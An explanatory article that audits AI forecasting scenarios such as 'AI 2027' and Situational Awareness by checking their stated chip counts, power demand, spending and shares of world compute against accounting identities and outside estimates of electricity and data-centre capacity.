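# Checking AI Scenarios Against the Power, Chips, Money and Labour They Imply

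## What quantities does an AI scenario commit itself to?

An AI scenario is a dated story about how artificial intelligence, and the world around it, might develop. Forecasters and research groups write scenarios to give a broad claim, such as "machines will outperform human experts within a few years", a sequence of events that other people can criticise. Those events depend on somebody manufacturing the chips, generating the electricity and paying for both. An audit checks whether the quantities in the story agree with one another and with what suppliers could deliver by the story's dates. It can't determine how capable an AI system will be, but it can show that the system would have to run in a data centre that nobody could have finished in time.

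A typical claim in an AI scenario is that by the end of 2027, the company runs a million copies of its model. A similar forecast accompanies "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement on the computing hardware behind the scenario, co-author Dean (2025) expects the leading AI company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI (one that outperforms the best humans in every field), at fifty times human thinking speed, on 6% of its hardware.

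The company uses 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that converts any AI chip into the number of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, with the same processing performance. The copies use six percent of these, or 900,000, which Dean rounds to a million. He puts the whole company's power use at about 10 gigawatts, or two thirds of a kilowatt per H100e, so the copies alone need about 0.6 gigawatts, more than half the output of a large power station. He prices hardware made in 2027 at $15,000 per H100e, not counting the building, so a million would cost about $15 billion. He also expects the company to have its own chip for running models by then, and 10,000 of those at $600,000 each would provide the same processing performance for $6 billion. He gives no figure for the construction workers and electricians needed.

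Running the copies takes 6% of the company's compute, but they exist only because the company uses most of the other 94% for training, generating training data and experiments. The sentence therefore implies the full 15 million H100e and 10 gigawatts. It also implies a computing bill, which Dean projects at $100 billion for 2027, and revenue of $140 billion to cover it.

"A million copies" also doesn't determine how much hardware is needed unless the speed is given, because the same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones. For a large model of early 2027, Dean calculates that 1,000 of the company's own chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens (word fragments) per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. His figures for the end of the year differ. His summary has a million copies at 500 words per second, while his table for the last quarter has 600,000 copies at 430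 tokens per second, less than half the total output. Perhaps the summary describes late December and the table the whole quarter.

### The units

A FLOP is one multiplication or addition of two numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Dean estimates that 100,000 H100s do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training in four months. Multiplying their peak speed by the time gives more than 10^27 FLOP, which is about three times too much because chips average only about a third of their peak speed during training.

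Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the same H100e convention, so H100e is a reasonable common unit. But it measures processing power, while running a finished model depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. The company chip in Dean's forecast counts as 100 H100s by processing power and 200 by bandwidth.

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of energy supply or use equal to one billion watts. A gigawatt-hour is the amount of energy supplied or used at one gigawatt for an hour. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, gives the example of a 10 GW cluster of chips running for a year. The cluster would use 87,600 gigawatt-hours, a little less than the state of Washington consumes in a year. Epoch AI and the power-industry research body EPRI forecast that the largest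 single training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. It is easy to confuse with the cost of using them. The $100 million often given as the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is roughly the rent on the chips for the length of the run, as Aschenbrenner points out in Situational Awareness. Building the cluster cost more like $500 million, and a company that wants one of the largest clusters in the world can't rent it for just three months.

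A run rate is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $1 billion in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned nothing from January to November. A fast-growing business therefore ends the year with a run rate well above its actual revenue for that year. Dean forecasts that the leading company will earn $45 billion during 2026 and reach a run rate of $50 billion by the end of it. But he also has revenue roughly tripling every year, which would put the December run rate nearer $75 billion. One of the two numbers is off, though not by enough to affect the rest of his forecast.

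Lead time is the gap between starting something and having it in use. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* gives about two years for an efficient gas-fired power plant and a decade for a large nuclear one. The *Compute Forecast* supplement to Europe 2031, a more recent scenario, assumes several years for large data centres even in optimistic cases. Subtracting the lead time from a scenario's date gives the latest date work could have started. If a scenario needs a new gas plant running in December 2027 and the plant takes two years to build, construction had to begin by December 2025, and readers can check whether it did.

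An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. In Aschenbrenner's trend, the computing power used for training grows by half an OOM per year, so it multiplies by about 3.2 each year and by 100 every four years.

### Four scenarios

Aschenbrenner extends that trend to the end of the decade. In Situational Awareness, the largest training cluster grows from about 10,000 H100e and 10 megawatts in 2022 to 100 million H100e and 100 GW around 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost over $1 trillion and take more than 20% of US electricity production. World investment in AI rises from about $150 billion in 2024 to $8 trillion in 2030. He presents these figures in two short tables, calls them rough back-of-the-envelope calculations and explains most of the columns in footnotes. He also thinks a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI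 that can do most human cognitive work. His main prediction could therefore be right even if his 2030 figures are completely wrong.

"AI 2027" follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each of its models to speed up research on the next, until during 2027 its AIs surpass all humans at all tasks. It has the most detailed hardware numbers of the four scenarios. Dean projects that the world's stock of AI hardware will grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, and he breaks this down by owner, use, cost and power. He calls his sections on production and ownership informed forecasts and his section on how the company divides its chips a best guess. The story, which Manuel reposted in part on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a warning that everything after 2026 is much less grounded and that the events of 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower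 or faster. At the slower pace, those events would last until the end of 2031, and chip makers would have four more years to supply the hardware.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, is closer to an argument about rates than a story. It describes physical production speeding up in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers and raise output about tenfold, through better workers (2x), better-run firms (3x) and office staff moving into manual jobs (2x). Then robots build robot factories, and the number of robots doubles in about a year at first. Finally, nanotechnology shortens the doubling time to days or weeks. Forethought shows its reasoning at each step, but it calls the paper a rough research note and sets resource limits aside for simplicity, so the paper gives no calendar dates and no totals for power or materials. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off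 an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar rate, arguing from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Forethought thanks Binder for pointing it to one of its two estimation methods.

The newest case is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios reported the proposal on 9 July 2026 in *First look* (2026). The plan can still be audited because, as Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?*, it comes with predictions of its effects. He quotes real GDP growth of about 50% in 2032 and a world stock of 60 billion H100e in 2034. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, give about 85% growth by 2032–33 and a ceiling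 of one doubling per year.

The numbers in "AI 2040" also change between versions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes over a dozen supplements, including one on economics, and a yearly payment to citizens that reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035. By October, Hamamoto was giving a figure of about $1 million for the same year. He advises people who quote the scenario to name the version they used, because the authors keep revising it.

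### Stated, derivable and undetermined quantities

An author states some quantities directly, such as OpenBrain's 15 million H100e in "AI 2027". The main risk with these is misreading what they count. Friedman, a critic of the scenario, gave OpenBrain 100 million H100e, a figure for the whole world's stock, and so calculated 70 GW of continuous demand. A commenter pointed out that OpenBrain uses 18% of a global total of 80 million, or a little over 14 million, so Friedman had overstated its chips and power demand about sevenfold.

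Other quantities can be calculated from what the author states, usually with one number borrowed from elsewhere. For example, "AI 2040" has 60 billion H100e. At the 550 watts that Dean expects per H100e made in 2027, they would draw 33,000 GW, about 24 times the total capacity of US power plants. If chips keep gaining efficiency at the 1.26x per year that he assumes, the figure for 2034 falls to about 6,500 GW, still nearly five times US capacity. So the scenario implies either a very large expansion of power supply or much faster progress in chip efficiency, and how much of each depends on the borrowed number. The borrowed number also matters for OpenBrain, which needs 10 GW on Dean's figures and 15 GW at the 1 kilowatt per H100e that Aschenbrenner uses.

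Scenarios also leave some quantities unstated, such as the number of electricians in "AI 2027" or the tonnes of steel in "The Industrial Explosion". An unstated value can't contradict anything, but we can work out the range of values that would let the story go ahead and ask whether any of them is realistic. This is fairer than guessing a single value, since a critic could choose one that is easy to attack and a defender could choose a convenient one.

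### What an audit can find

The mildest problem a check can find is that a quantity has no precedent. Forethought's one-year robot doubling is an example, since Forethought itself says the world's most recent doubling took six years. A lack of precedent is weak evidence against a scenario, partly because the result depends so much on the comparison chosen. A trillion dollars of AI investment per year by 2027 would be about 3% of US GDP, while the Manhattan and Apollo programmes peaked at 0.4%. But Aschenbrenner notes in Situational Awareness that private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 totalled about 40% of GDP, or around 4% per year for a decade.

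A scenario has a somewhat worse problem if it requires more of something than anyone has ordered or begun to build. In 2024 US utilities expected electricity demand to grow 4.7% over five years, while Aschenbrenner's largest cluster alone would need about 20% of current US generation within six. Plans can change when money is available, though, and the same utilities had recently raised their estimate from 2.6%. The gap is a serious problem when the scenario's date is closer than the lead time, because the orders would already have to have been placed.

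A scenario has a more serious problem if it needs a quantity that the supply chain could not deliver by the date even with unlimited money. Aschenbrenner's overall chip demand for 2030 is four times the 2024 leading-edge output of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips. TSMC had roughly doubled its output in five years and would have to expand at least twice as fast. He thinks dozens of new plants at about $20 billion each could meet the demand. Someone who thinks the makers of chip-making machines can't keep up would call the same demand undeliverable, but that judgment rests on a forecast of maximum output, which can be wrong. It also applies only to a particular date and method. A nuclear plant can't be ready in three years but a gas plant might be, and a scenario delayed from 2030 to 2033 may become feasible without other changes.

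Only a contradiction or a physical impossibility refutes a story outright. Milder findings come from comparing the story with the past, the order books or an estimate of what factories can do, and any of these can change or be misjudged. We can identify a contradiction without a forecast, because if a company in a story owns more chips than the world has made by that date, the two figures can't both be true, however much money or political will there is. The usual way to catch this is with an accounting identity, such as the rule that a stock can't exceed everything ever added to it.

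When a sentence in a scenario contradicts the rest, how much else has to be rejected depends on the smallest correction that removes the contradiction. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement quoted a footnote in which world GDP grows "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s, which would multiply it by a one followed by 200 zeros. Deleting "orders of magnitude" leaves 200-fold growth, or about 70% per year, which is extraordinary but in line with the rest of the scenario. Forethought gives US manufacturing output as $2.6 billion from $5.4 billion of physical capital. It must mean trillions, and correcting both figures doesn't change the ratio it relies on.

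Correcting an inconsistency sometimes changes a scenario's other figures. Dean gives OpenBrain's own chip 17.8 terabytes of memory, but his footnote describes 360 memory stacks of 24 gigabytes each, which total 8.6 terabytes. Stacks of about 49 gigabytes would give 17.8 terabytes. If the footnote is right, each chip has room for about 70 copies of the large early-2027 model at once instead of 440.

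## How does stock-and-flow accounting expose contradictions in a story?

A stock is an amount that exists at one moment, such as the AI chips installed around the world on 31 December. A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips that factories make during a year. Stock-and-flow accounting means writing down how stocks and flows must fit together and then checking whether a scenario's numbers do. Four equations are enough for most checks of AI hardware, with all chips counted in H100e:

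- Chips at year end = chips at the start + production − retirements, or S(t) = S(t−1) + P(t) − R(t).
- Power = the sum, over every vintage still in use, of chips times watts per chip, or W(t) = Σ n(v,t) × w(v). A vintage v is all the chips made in one year.
- Spending = chips bought × cost of each, or K(t) = P(t) × c(t).
- A company's compute = world stock × the company's share of it, or C(t) = S(t) × s(t).

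These are identities, so they are true by definition. If a story breaks one, either a number is wrong or two numbers that look comparable measure different things.

The method comes from economics, where it is called stock-flow consistent modelling. Exploring Economics' *Stock-Flow Consistent Macroeconomics* explains it with a bath, in which the water is the stock and the tap and plug control the flows. Wynne Godley and Marc Lavoie's 2007 textbook *Monetary Economics* set out the standard version for whole economies. James Cook University's *An Introduction to SFC Modelling* quotes its central rule, that everything comes from somewhere and goes somewhere, so one person's spending is always another's income. The approach grew out of earlier work by Morris Copeland, on flow-of-funds accounts, and James Tobin at Yale, and became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–9. An audit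 of an AI scenario needs only the bookkeeping, not the equations that economists add to predict how households, firms and banks behave.

### Retirements in the "AI 2027" table

Dean's production table for 2023 to 2027 has enough rows to test the first three identities. He builds the production row from forecasts of chip area, packaging and memory. In the table below, the rows for retirements and for power by vintage are calculated from his other rows.

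| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| World stock at year end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Implied retirements (million H100e) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Watts per H100e made that year | 1,300 | 1,000 | 750 | 700 | 550 |
| Power calculated by vintage (GW) | 5.2 | 9.6 | 15.9 | 29.8 | 62.8 |
| Power in Dean's table (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

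In a note to the table, Dean puts the stock before 2023 at about 2 million H100e. Adding the 2 million made in 2023 gives the 4 million he lists, so owners retired none that year. Adding the 5 million made in 2024 should give 9 million, but he lists 8.5 million, so owners must have retired half a million. The same subtraction gives 1.5 million retired in 2025, 3 million in 2026 and none in 2027.

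These retirements don't quite fit Dean's assumption, in another note, that chips last about four years. If owners retire the oldest chips first, the 2 million from before 2023 are gone by the end of 2025. The 3 million retired in 2026 must then include everything made in 2023 and a million chips made in 2024, which are at most three years old. Owners retire none in 2027, when chips from 2023 would have reached the age of four. A strict four-year life would give a stock of 43 million at the end of 2026 and 101 million at the end of 2027. The table is about 3 million off the first figure and almost exactly matches the second, probably because Dean rounded the 2026 figure.

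The stock at the end of 2027 can't exceed the 40 million chips that existed at the start of the year plus the 60 million made during it. Dean's figure of 100 million equals that maximum. If he had written 110 million, the table would contradict itself, because owners can't retire a negative number of chips. But any figure between 60 and 100 million would pass, since retirements could explain the difference. The test becomes much stricter when an author also says how long chips last.

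### Power by vintage

Dean's figure for power in 2027 is 62 GW. Multiplying the whole stock of 100 million H100e by that year's 550 watts per H100e gives 55 GW, which is too low because 40 million of them are older and use more power for the same performance.

Counting chips by the year they were made fixes this. The 60 million H100e made in 2027 draw 33 GW, the 25 million from 2026 draw 17.5 GW, the 11 million from 2025 draw 8.25 GW, and the 4 million left from 2024 draw 4 GW, which totals 62.75 GW. Dean gives no wattage for chips made before 2023, so the calculation for the early years uses his 2023 figure of 1,300 watts for those too.

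The results are higher than Dean's figures in all five years, but by less than 1 GW, and rounding each one down to a whole gigawatt gives his figures exactly. His spreadsheet probably does the same sum and drops the decimals. His total rises by 33 GW between 2026 and 2027, which is what the new chips alone would draw, so he seems to keep every old chip running that year.

Retiring old chips affects power demand more than computing capacity. If owners had kept the 5 million H100e retired in the table, the world would have 5% more processing performance at the end of 2027 but would need 10% more power, for a total of about 69 GW. An H100e made in 2023 uses 2.4 times as much electricity as one made in 2027. A company short of power but not of chips would therefore scrap its old hardware early, and a scenario that assumes a power shortage should have more retirements than one that doesn't.

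Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* applies the same method to real sales. It groups the chips by model, multiplies each model's unit count by its rated power and by its cost, and gives low, central and high estimates. Dean's table has only single figures, which makes an exact match look more impressive than it is.

### Spending

The third identity seems to fail. Multiplying Dean's production by his cost per H100e gives less than his spending row in every year, and the gap reaches $125 billion in 2025.

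| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production × cost per H100e ($ billion) | 100 | 200 | 275 | 500 | 900 |
| Total spending in Dean's table ($ billion) | 110 | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Difference ($ billion) | 10 | 70 | 125 | 100 | 100 |
| Power for chips made that year (GW) | 2.6 | 5 | 8.3 | 17.5 | 33 |
| Difference per GW ($ billion) | 4 | 14 | 15 | 6 | 3 |

Dean explains the gap in two notes. His cost per H100e covers servers and networking, while his spending row also includes the data centre with its cooling and power supply. The difference between the two rows is therefore what he allows for infrastructure.

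That allowance can be checked against outside prices. The forum post *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) puts a 1 GW site at $10–15 billion for buildings, cooling and power, plus $30–35 billion for computing hardware. Dean's hardware prices agree well with this, since a gigawatt in 2025 runs 1.33 million of his H100e, which cost $33 billion at $25,000 each. His infrastructure allowance also fits in 2024 and 2025, when it is about $15 billion per gigawatt.

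By 2027 the allowance has fallen to $3 billion per gigawatt. At the post's prices, the data centres for that year's chips would cost $330–495 billion instead of $100 billion, and total spending would be $1.2–1.4 trillion. Developers pay for some building work before the chips arrive, which could move part of the bill into 2026. But the 2026 allowance is also low, and in 2027 developers would already be paying for sites that open in 2028. Unless data centres become several times cheaper, which Dean doesn't predict, his 2027 spending figure is too low by a few hundred billion dollars, so the gap that the notes explain should probably be bigger.

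### Shares of the world total

Dean expects the leading AI company to use 15–20% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 but to own only 6%, renting the rest from cloud companies. Six percent of the world's 100 million H100 equivalents is 6 million. At $15,000 each, they would cost $90 billion, the amount he says the company will spend on its own hardware.

His figures for the other owners are less consistent. He says that Meta's share falls to 9%, which would be 9 million H100e, but gives it 7.5 million in the same passage. He later says that Meta devotes 80% of its compute, or 6% of the world total, to developing advanced AI, which fits 7.5 million but not 9 million. He gives Elon Musk's company xAI an ownership share of 9%, then says that it uses all the compute it owns and has a usage share of 12%.

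The owners' shares have to add up to 100%. They total exactly 100% if Meta and xAI each have 9%, and 101.5% if Meta has 7.5% and xAI has 12%. The extra 1.5% could easily be rounding, so the total doesn't show which correction is right, though the second agrees with everything else Dean says about the two companies. Neither correction would change the leading company's compute.

Dean projects that Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI together add 9.7 million H100e during 2025, out of world production of 11 million. Everyone else, including all of China and cloud firms such as Oracle and CoreWeave, would have had to share the remaining 1.3 million. In 2024, on his estimates, they got 1.75 million out of 5 million. This isn't impossible, but he describes the smaller buyers as only "somewhat crowded out", which understates a fall from 35% of new chips to 12%. He probably estimated the five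 companies' purchases separately from the world total and didn't reconcile them.

The share identity also limits how long a company can outgrow its industry. Dean has the leading company's compute growing 3.4-fold a year, because the world stock grows 2.25-fold and the company's share grows 1.5-fold. If a company had 20% of the world stock at the end of 2027 and its share kept growing at that rate, it would own or rent every AI chip in the world after four years. After that, its compute could grow only as fast as the world stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) makes the same calculation for Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world stock triples, they have about 80% within five years. A scenario that extends a company's recent growth into the 2030s therefore needs either much faster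 chip production or a slowdown in the company's growth.

### Mistakes that the identities catch

Suppose a reader takes the 100 million H100e in Dean's table, which is the stock at the end of 2027, for the number made that year. The hardware bill would rise from $900 billion to $1.5 trillion. The first identity shows the mistake, because the world began the year with 40 million, and making 100 million more while ending with 100 million would mean scrapping every older chip.

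Stocks and flows are easier to confuse when they are in dollars. According to *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute*, a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $40–50 billion to build but $9–11 billion a year to pay off and run. Either figure could reasonably be given as the cost of a gigawatt, though they differ more than fourfold. The term "total cost of ownership" can also mean either a yearly cost or a one-off price. In Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*, it is $8.5 million per megawatt per year, while Dean uses it for the one-off price of an H100e.

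Dean may have mixed the two himself. His yearly table gives the leading company a computing bill of $100 billion in 2027, but the figures in his quarterly table add up to $120 billion. Dividing each bill by the average number of H100e in use gives an implied yearly rent per chip. In the yearly table, this rent falls from $24,000 in 2024 to $16,000 in 2025, $10,000 in 2026 and about $9,300 in 2027. In the quarterly table, it falls to $7,500 in 2026 and then rises to about $11,200 in 2027, even though hardware gets a quarter cheaper that year. Perhaps the quarterly figures for 2027 include some spending on the company's own data centres as well as rent. The yearly table looks sounder, and its $16 billion for 2025 matches the press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending that Epoch AI cites.

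Confusing peak and average power produces errors of a similar size. Dean's 550 watts for 2027 is the peak draw of an Nvidia Rubin chip, about 3,300 watts, divided by six because the chip performs like six H100s. His 62 GW is therefore the most that the world's AI data centres could draw at once, and multiplying it by the 8,760 hours in a year would overstate the electricity they use. For all data centres in 2026, the research firm Gartner forecasts 132 GW of peak capacity and 565 terawatt-hours of consumption, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. That consumption averages about 64 GW, just under half of the peak. AI servers are probably busier than the average server, so the gap should be smaller for them, but scenario writers still have to specify which figure they mean. Friedman described his 70 GW both as the draw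 at full load and as continuous. Checking Dean's table would also have revealed that Friedman had confused the world's chips with one company's, since the table puts the whole world's need at only 62 GW at the end of 2027.

A share must also be applied to the total it was calculated from. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. It estimates that about 20 million H100e of AI chips had been sold by then, but only 12 to 16 million were probably running, because new chips take months to install. OpenAI therefore had about 8.5% of the chips sold, or up to 14% of those running. Applying the 14% to the 20 million sold would give OpenAI 2.8 million, over a million too many. Shares also depend on the unit used. The *Compute Forecast* supplement to Europe 2031 gives China about 5% of the world's AI compute in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts, because Chinese chips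 need more power for the same work.

Finally, a story's totals can include the same chip twice. Microsoft owns chips that OpenAI rents, so adding Microsoft's compute to OpenAI's gives a total that is too high. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* keeps the chips a developer uses separate from the chips it owns. One borderline case is the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which OpenAI neither controls nor pays for. Epoch AI leaves these out, and says the choice may change its estimates for developers by 10–25%. Adding the leading company's $100 billion computing bill to the world's $1 trillion of AI spending makes the same mistake in dollars, because the bill is mostly how cloud companies earn back what they spent on the chips.

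Within a single company, the uses of compute should add up to the total. Dean divides the leading company's compute among training, synthetic data, experiments, running AI researchers, serving customers and monitoring. The shares add up to 100% in five of his seven periods and 99% in the other two, where rounding explains the missing point, so his forecast doesn't assign the same chip to two uses. But the monitoring share doesn't follow his stated rule, which is to add the shares for customers and AI researchers and divide by 20. For the end of 2027 that gives 1%, but his table has 4%. The extra three points are about 450,000 H100e, half of what he sets aside to run the million superintelligent copies.

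### Consistent numbers that are wrong

If we double every chip count in the table, production in 2027 becomes 120 million H100e, the stock 200 million, the power 124 GW and the spending $2 trillion, and all four identities still hold. The checks in this section therefore cannot show whether an author has overestimated chip production by a constant factor. Only evidence from outside the story, such as a count of the machines that factories need, can reveal that mistake.

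This has already come up with the "AI 2027" forecast. According to the Europe 2031 supplement, the AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that AI data centres would reach 435 GW in 2030. The supplement projects only about 370 GW, and not until 2031, because it predicts a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Readers could not have found this shortage from the production table.

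Consistent numbers can also be too low. The same supplement puts AI data-centre capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, twice Dean's 15 GW for the end of 2025. Dean's chip count was close, since his opening stock plus production up to then comes to 20 million H100e, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of sales. Most of the difference must be in the watts per chip. His table implies an average of about 830 watts per H100e at that date, while OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 GW of capacity for 1.7 million H100e, or about 1,100 watts each. Less efficient Chinese chips and capacity still waiting for hardware may account for some of the rest.

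## How much electricity do the scenarios need, and can it be supplied?

Dean's power figures look low mainly because he allows so few watts for each chip. Nvidia's 700-watt rating for the H100 covers only the chip. The server also contains ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, which roughly double the power draw, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper with forecasts by Epoch AI. The building adds another 10–30%, so a data centre needs 1,540 to 1,820 watts for each H100.

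xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis is a real example. It held at least 100,000 H100s and had a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt), or at most 1,500 watts per chip. Epoch AI goes from chip to site in one step by multiplying the chip's rating by 2.5, a ratio it took from a data centre with Nvidia's newer GB200 servers. That gives 1,750 watts for an H100.

Newer chips do more work per watt. EPRI rates the B200, the H100's successor, at 1,000 watts and 2.27 times the H100's performance. That is 440 watts per H100e for the chip and, with the same multiplier, about 1,100 watts for the site. Dean allows 700 to 750 watts per H100e for hardware made in 2025 and 2026. If his 2027 figures are too low by the same proportion, "AI 2027" would need about 93 GW for AI worldwide instead of 62, and 15 GW for the leading company instead of 10. This correction is rough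 because much of the 2027 hardware belongs to the Rubin generation, whose power draw Dean had to guess.

Aschenbrenner rounded an estimate of 1,400 watts per H100 down to 1,000 to allow for better chips. This works well for 2026, but he keeps the same figure until 2030, while EPRI reports that AI chips have become 26–40% more efficient each year. Even at the slower rate, a chip made in late 2029 would need only about 350 watts per H100e, including the power used by the rest of the site. The 100 million H100e in his 2030 cluster would then draw about 35 GW, not 100. Aschenbrenner mentions this possibility in a note and says he would expect companies to use the same power and get more computing from it, so the 100 GW is a guess about how much power companies will choose to use.

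A site's yearly energy use depends on how close to its peak power it runs on average. Experts told Epoch AI in 2024 that 40–50% of peak was typical for data centres, and the Virginia utility Dominion reported 60%. The share is probably higher for AI clusters, because EPRI doesn't expect owners to leave such expensive chips idle. A company with 10 GW of peak power would use 53 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand gigawatt-hours each) a year at 60% of peak and 79 TWh at 90%, compared with about 27 TWh for Oregon.

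### The demands side by side

The table below compares the scenarios' electricity demand with US generating capacity (about 1,300 GW) and average US output (about 485 GW, or 4,250 TWh a year). In the worldwide rows, the US figures are only for scale.

| Demand | Date | GW | Share of US capacity | Share of average US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster, Situational Awareness | 2026 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
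| Largest cluster, Situational Awareness | 2028 | 10 | 0.8% | 2% |
| Largest cluster, Situational Awareness | 2030 | 100 | 8% | 21% |
| All AI worldwide, Situational Awareness | 2030 | 485 | 37% | 100% |
| Leading company, "AI 2027" | Dec 2027 | 10 | 0.8% | 2% |
| AI in the US, "AI 2027" | Dec 2027 | 50 | 4% | 10% |
| All AI worldwide, "AI 2027" | Dec 2027 | 62 | 5% | 13% |
| Largest training run, EPRI | 2030 | 4–16 | 0.3–1.2% | 0.8–3% |

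EPRI's published range of 4 to 16 GW comes from three growth rates. Training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, hardware efficiency improves by 33–52% a year, and training runs get 10–20% longer each year, which spreads the same energy over more days. Dividing compute growth by the other two gives power growth of about 2.6-fold a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9. EPRI gives a starting point of around 100 MW in early 2025. Five years of growth from exactly 100 MW would give 5 to 20 GW, so EPRI must have used a starting value nearer 80 MW.

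Aschenbrenner's largest cluster grows 3.2-fold a year because he leaves out efficiency gains. EPRI's rate is 2.6-fold, and over eight years the higher rate gives about five times as much growth. The two figures also measure slightly different things, since a training run may not fill the whole data centre that hosts it.

EPRI did not model limits on power supply and says it is unclear whether 10 GW training runs will be feasible by 2030. Its range therefore describes what companies would want if their training runs kept growing, and supply has to be checked separately.

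### Capacity, average output and growth

Dean says that 50 GW of AI data centres would be about 3.5% of US power capacity. This is correct, but capacity is what all the country's power plants could produce at full output, and they never all run at full output together. Solar farms produce nothing at night, and some gas plants run only on the hottest days. 50 GW is about 10% of average US output. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts air conditioning at 12% of US electricity and lighting at 8%.

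The 10% is a little high as a share of consumption, because it assumes that data centres run at their peak all year. At two thirds of peak, the share would be about 7%, which is still twice the 3.5% Dean gives. A reader who saw only Dean's figure would probably conclude that the power would be easy to supply.

Neither percentage measures how much new supply the story requires. Dean puts 50 of the world's 60 GW in the US. If the US share was the same in 2025, its AI demand rises from about 12 GW to 50 GW in two years, or 19 GW a year. In *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and use, forecasts that US electricity consumption will grow by close to 2% a year until 2030. That adds about 10 GW of average demand each year across all uses. If average AI demand is two thirds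 of peak, AI alone would add nearly 13 GW in each of the two years. So either the IEA forecast is too low or the story puts too much AI in the US too soon.

### How much power AI uses now

Colossus 2, xAI's newer site, was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 MW. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic had passed it, at about 1,037 MW according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824 MW. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* also puts New Carlisle and Colossus 2 in the top two.

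Those figures count only the computing hardware. To include cooling, Epoch AI normally multiplies by 1.2 for large cloud companies and by 1.4 for others. New Carlisle then needs about 1,240 MW and Colossus 2 about 1,320 MW, which would reverse their order. The estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time, so outsiders can't be sure which is bigger. But the 1 GW cluster that Aschenbrenner forecast for 2026 has arrived on time, whether or not cooling is counted. He expected a cluster of that size to cost tens of billions of dollars and draw as much power as the Hoover Dam produces.

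If anything, his total for all AI was too low. He expected AI to use 5% of US electricity production in 2026, or about 24 GW. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load. Actual use was lower because some of those chips had not yet been installed, but Ostrovsky estimates it at tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, comparable to New York State's peak demand.

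The IEA's figures measure energy rather than power, and they cover all data centres, including those that host websites and company records. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts their consumption in 2025 at 485 TWh, an average of 55 GW. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that this was 17% more than in 2024, while world electricity demand grew 3%. Consumption at AI-focused data centres grew 50%, according to Enlit World's account of the IEA's findings.

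The IEA projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world demand, and that consumption at AI-focused sites will triple in five years. That is growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate. Other forecasters do not expect this slowdown. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites a projection by the research institute RAND that AI will need 68 GW in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030.

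The IEA and RAND figures differ partly because the IEA's is for energy and RAND's is for peak power. The IEA's 950 TWh a year is an average of 108 GW, which would require about 217 GW of capacity if data centres ran at half their peak. But that covers every data centre in the world, and RAND's upper figure for AI alone is about 50% higher. The IEA expects near-term bottlenecks and says that growth will depend on investors' expectations, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the current boom lasts.

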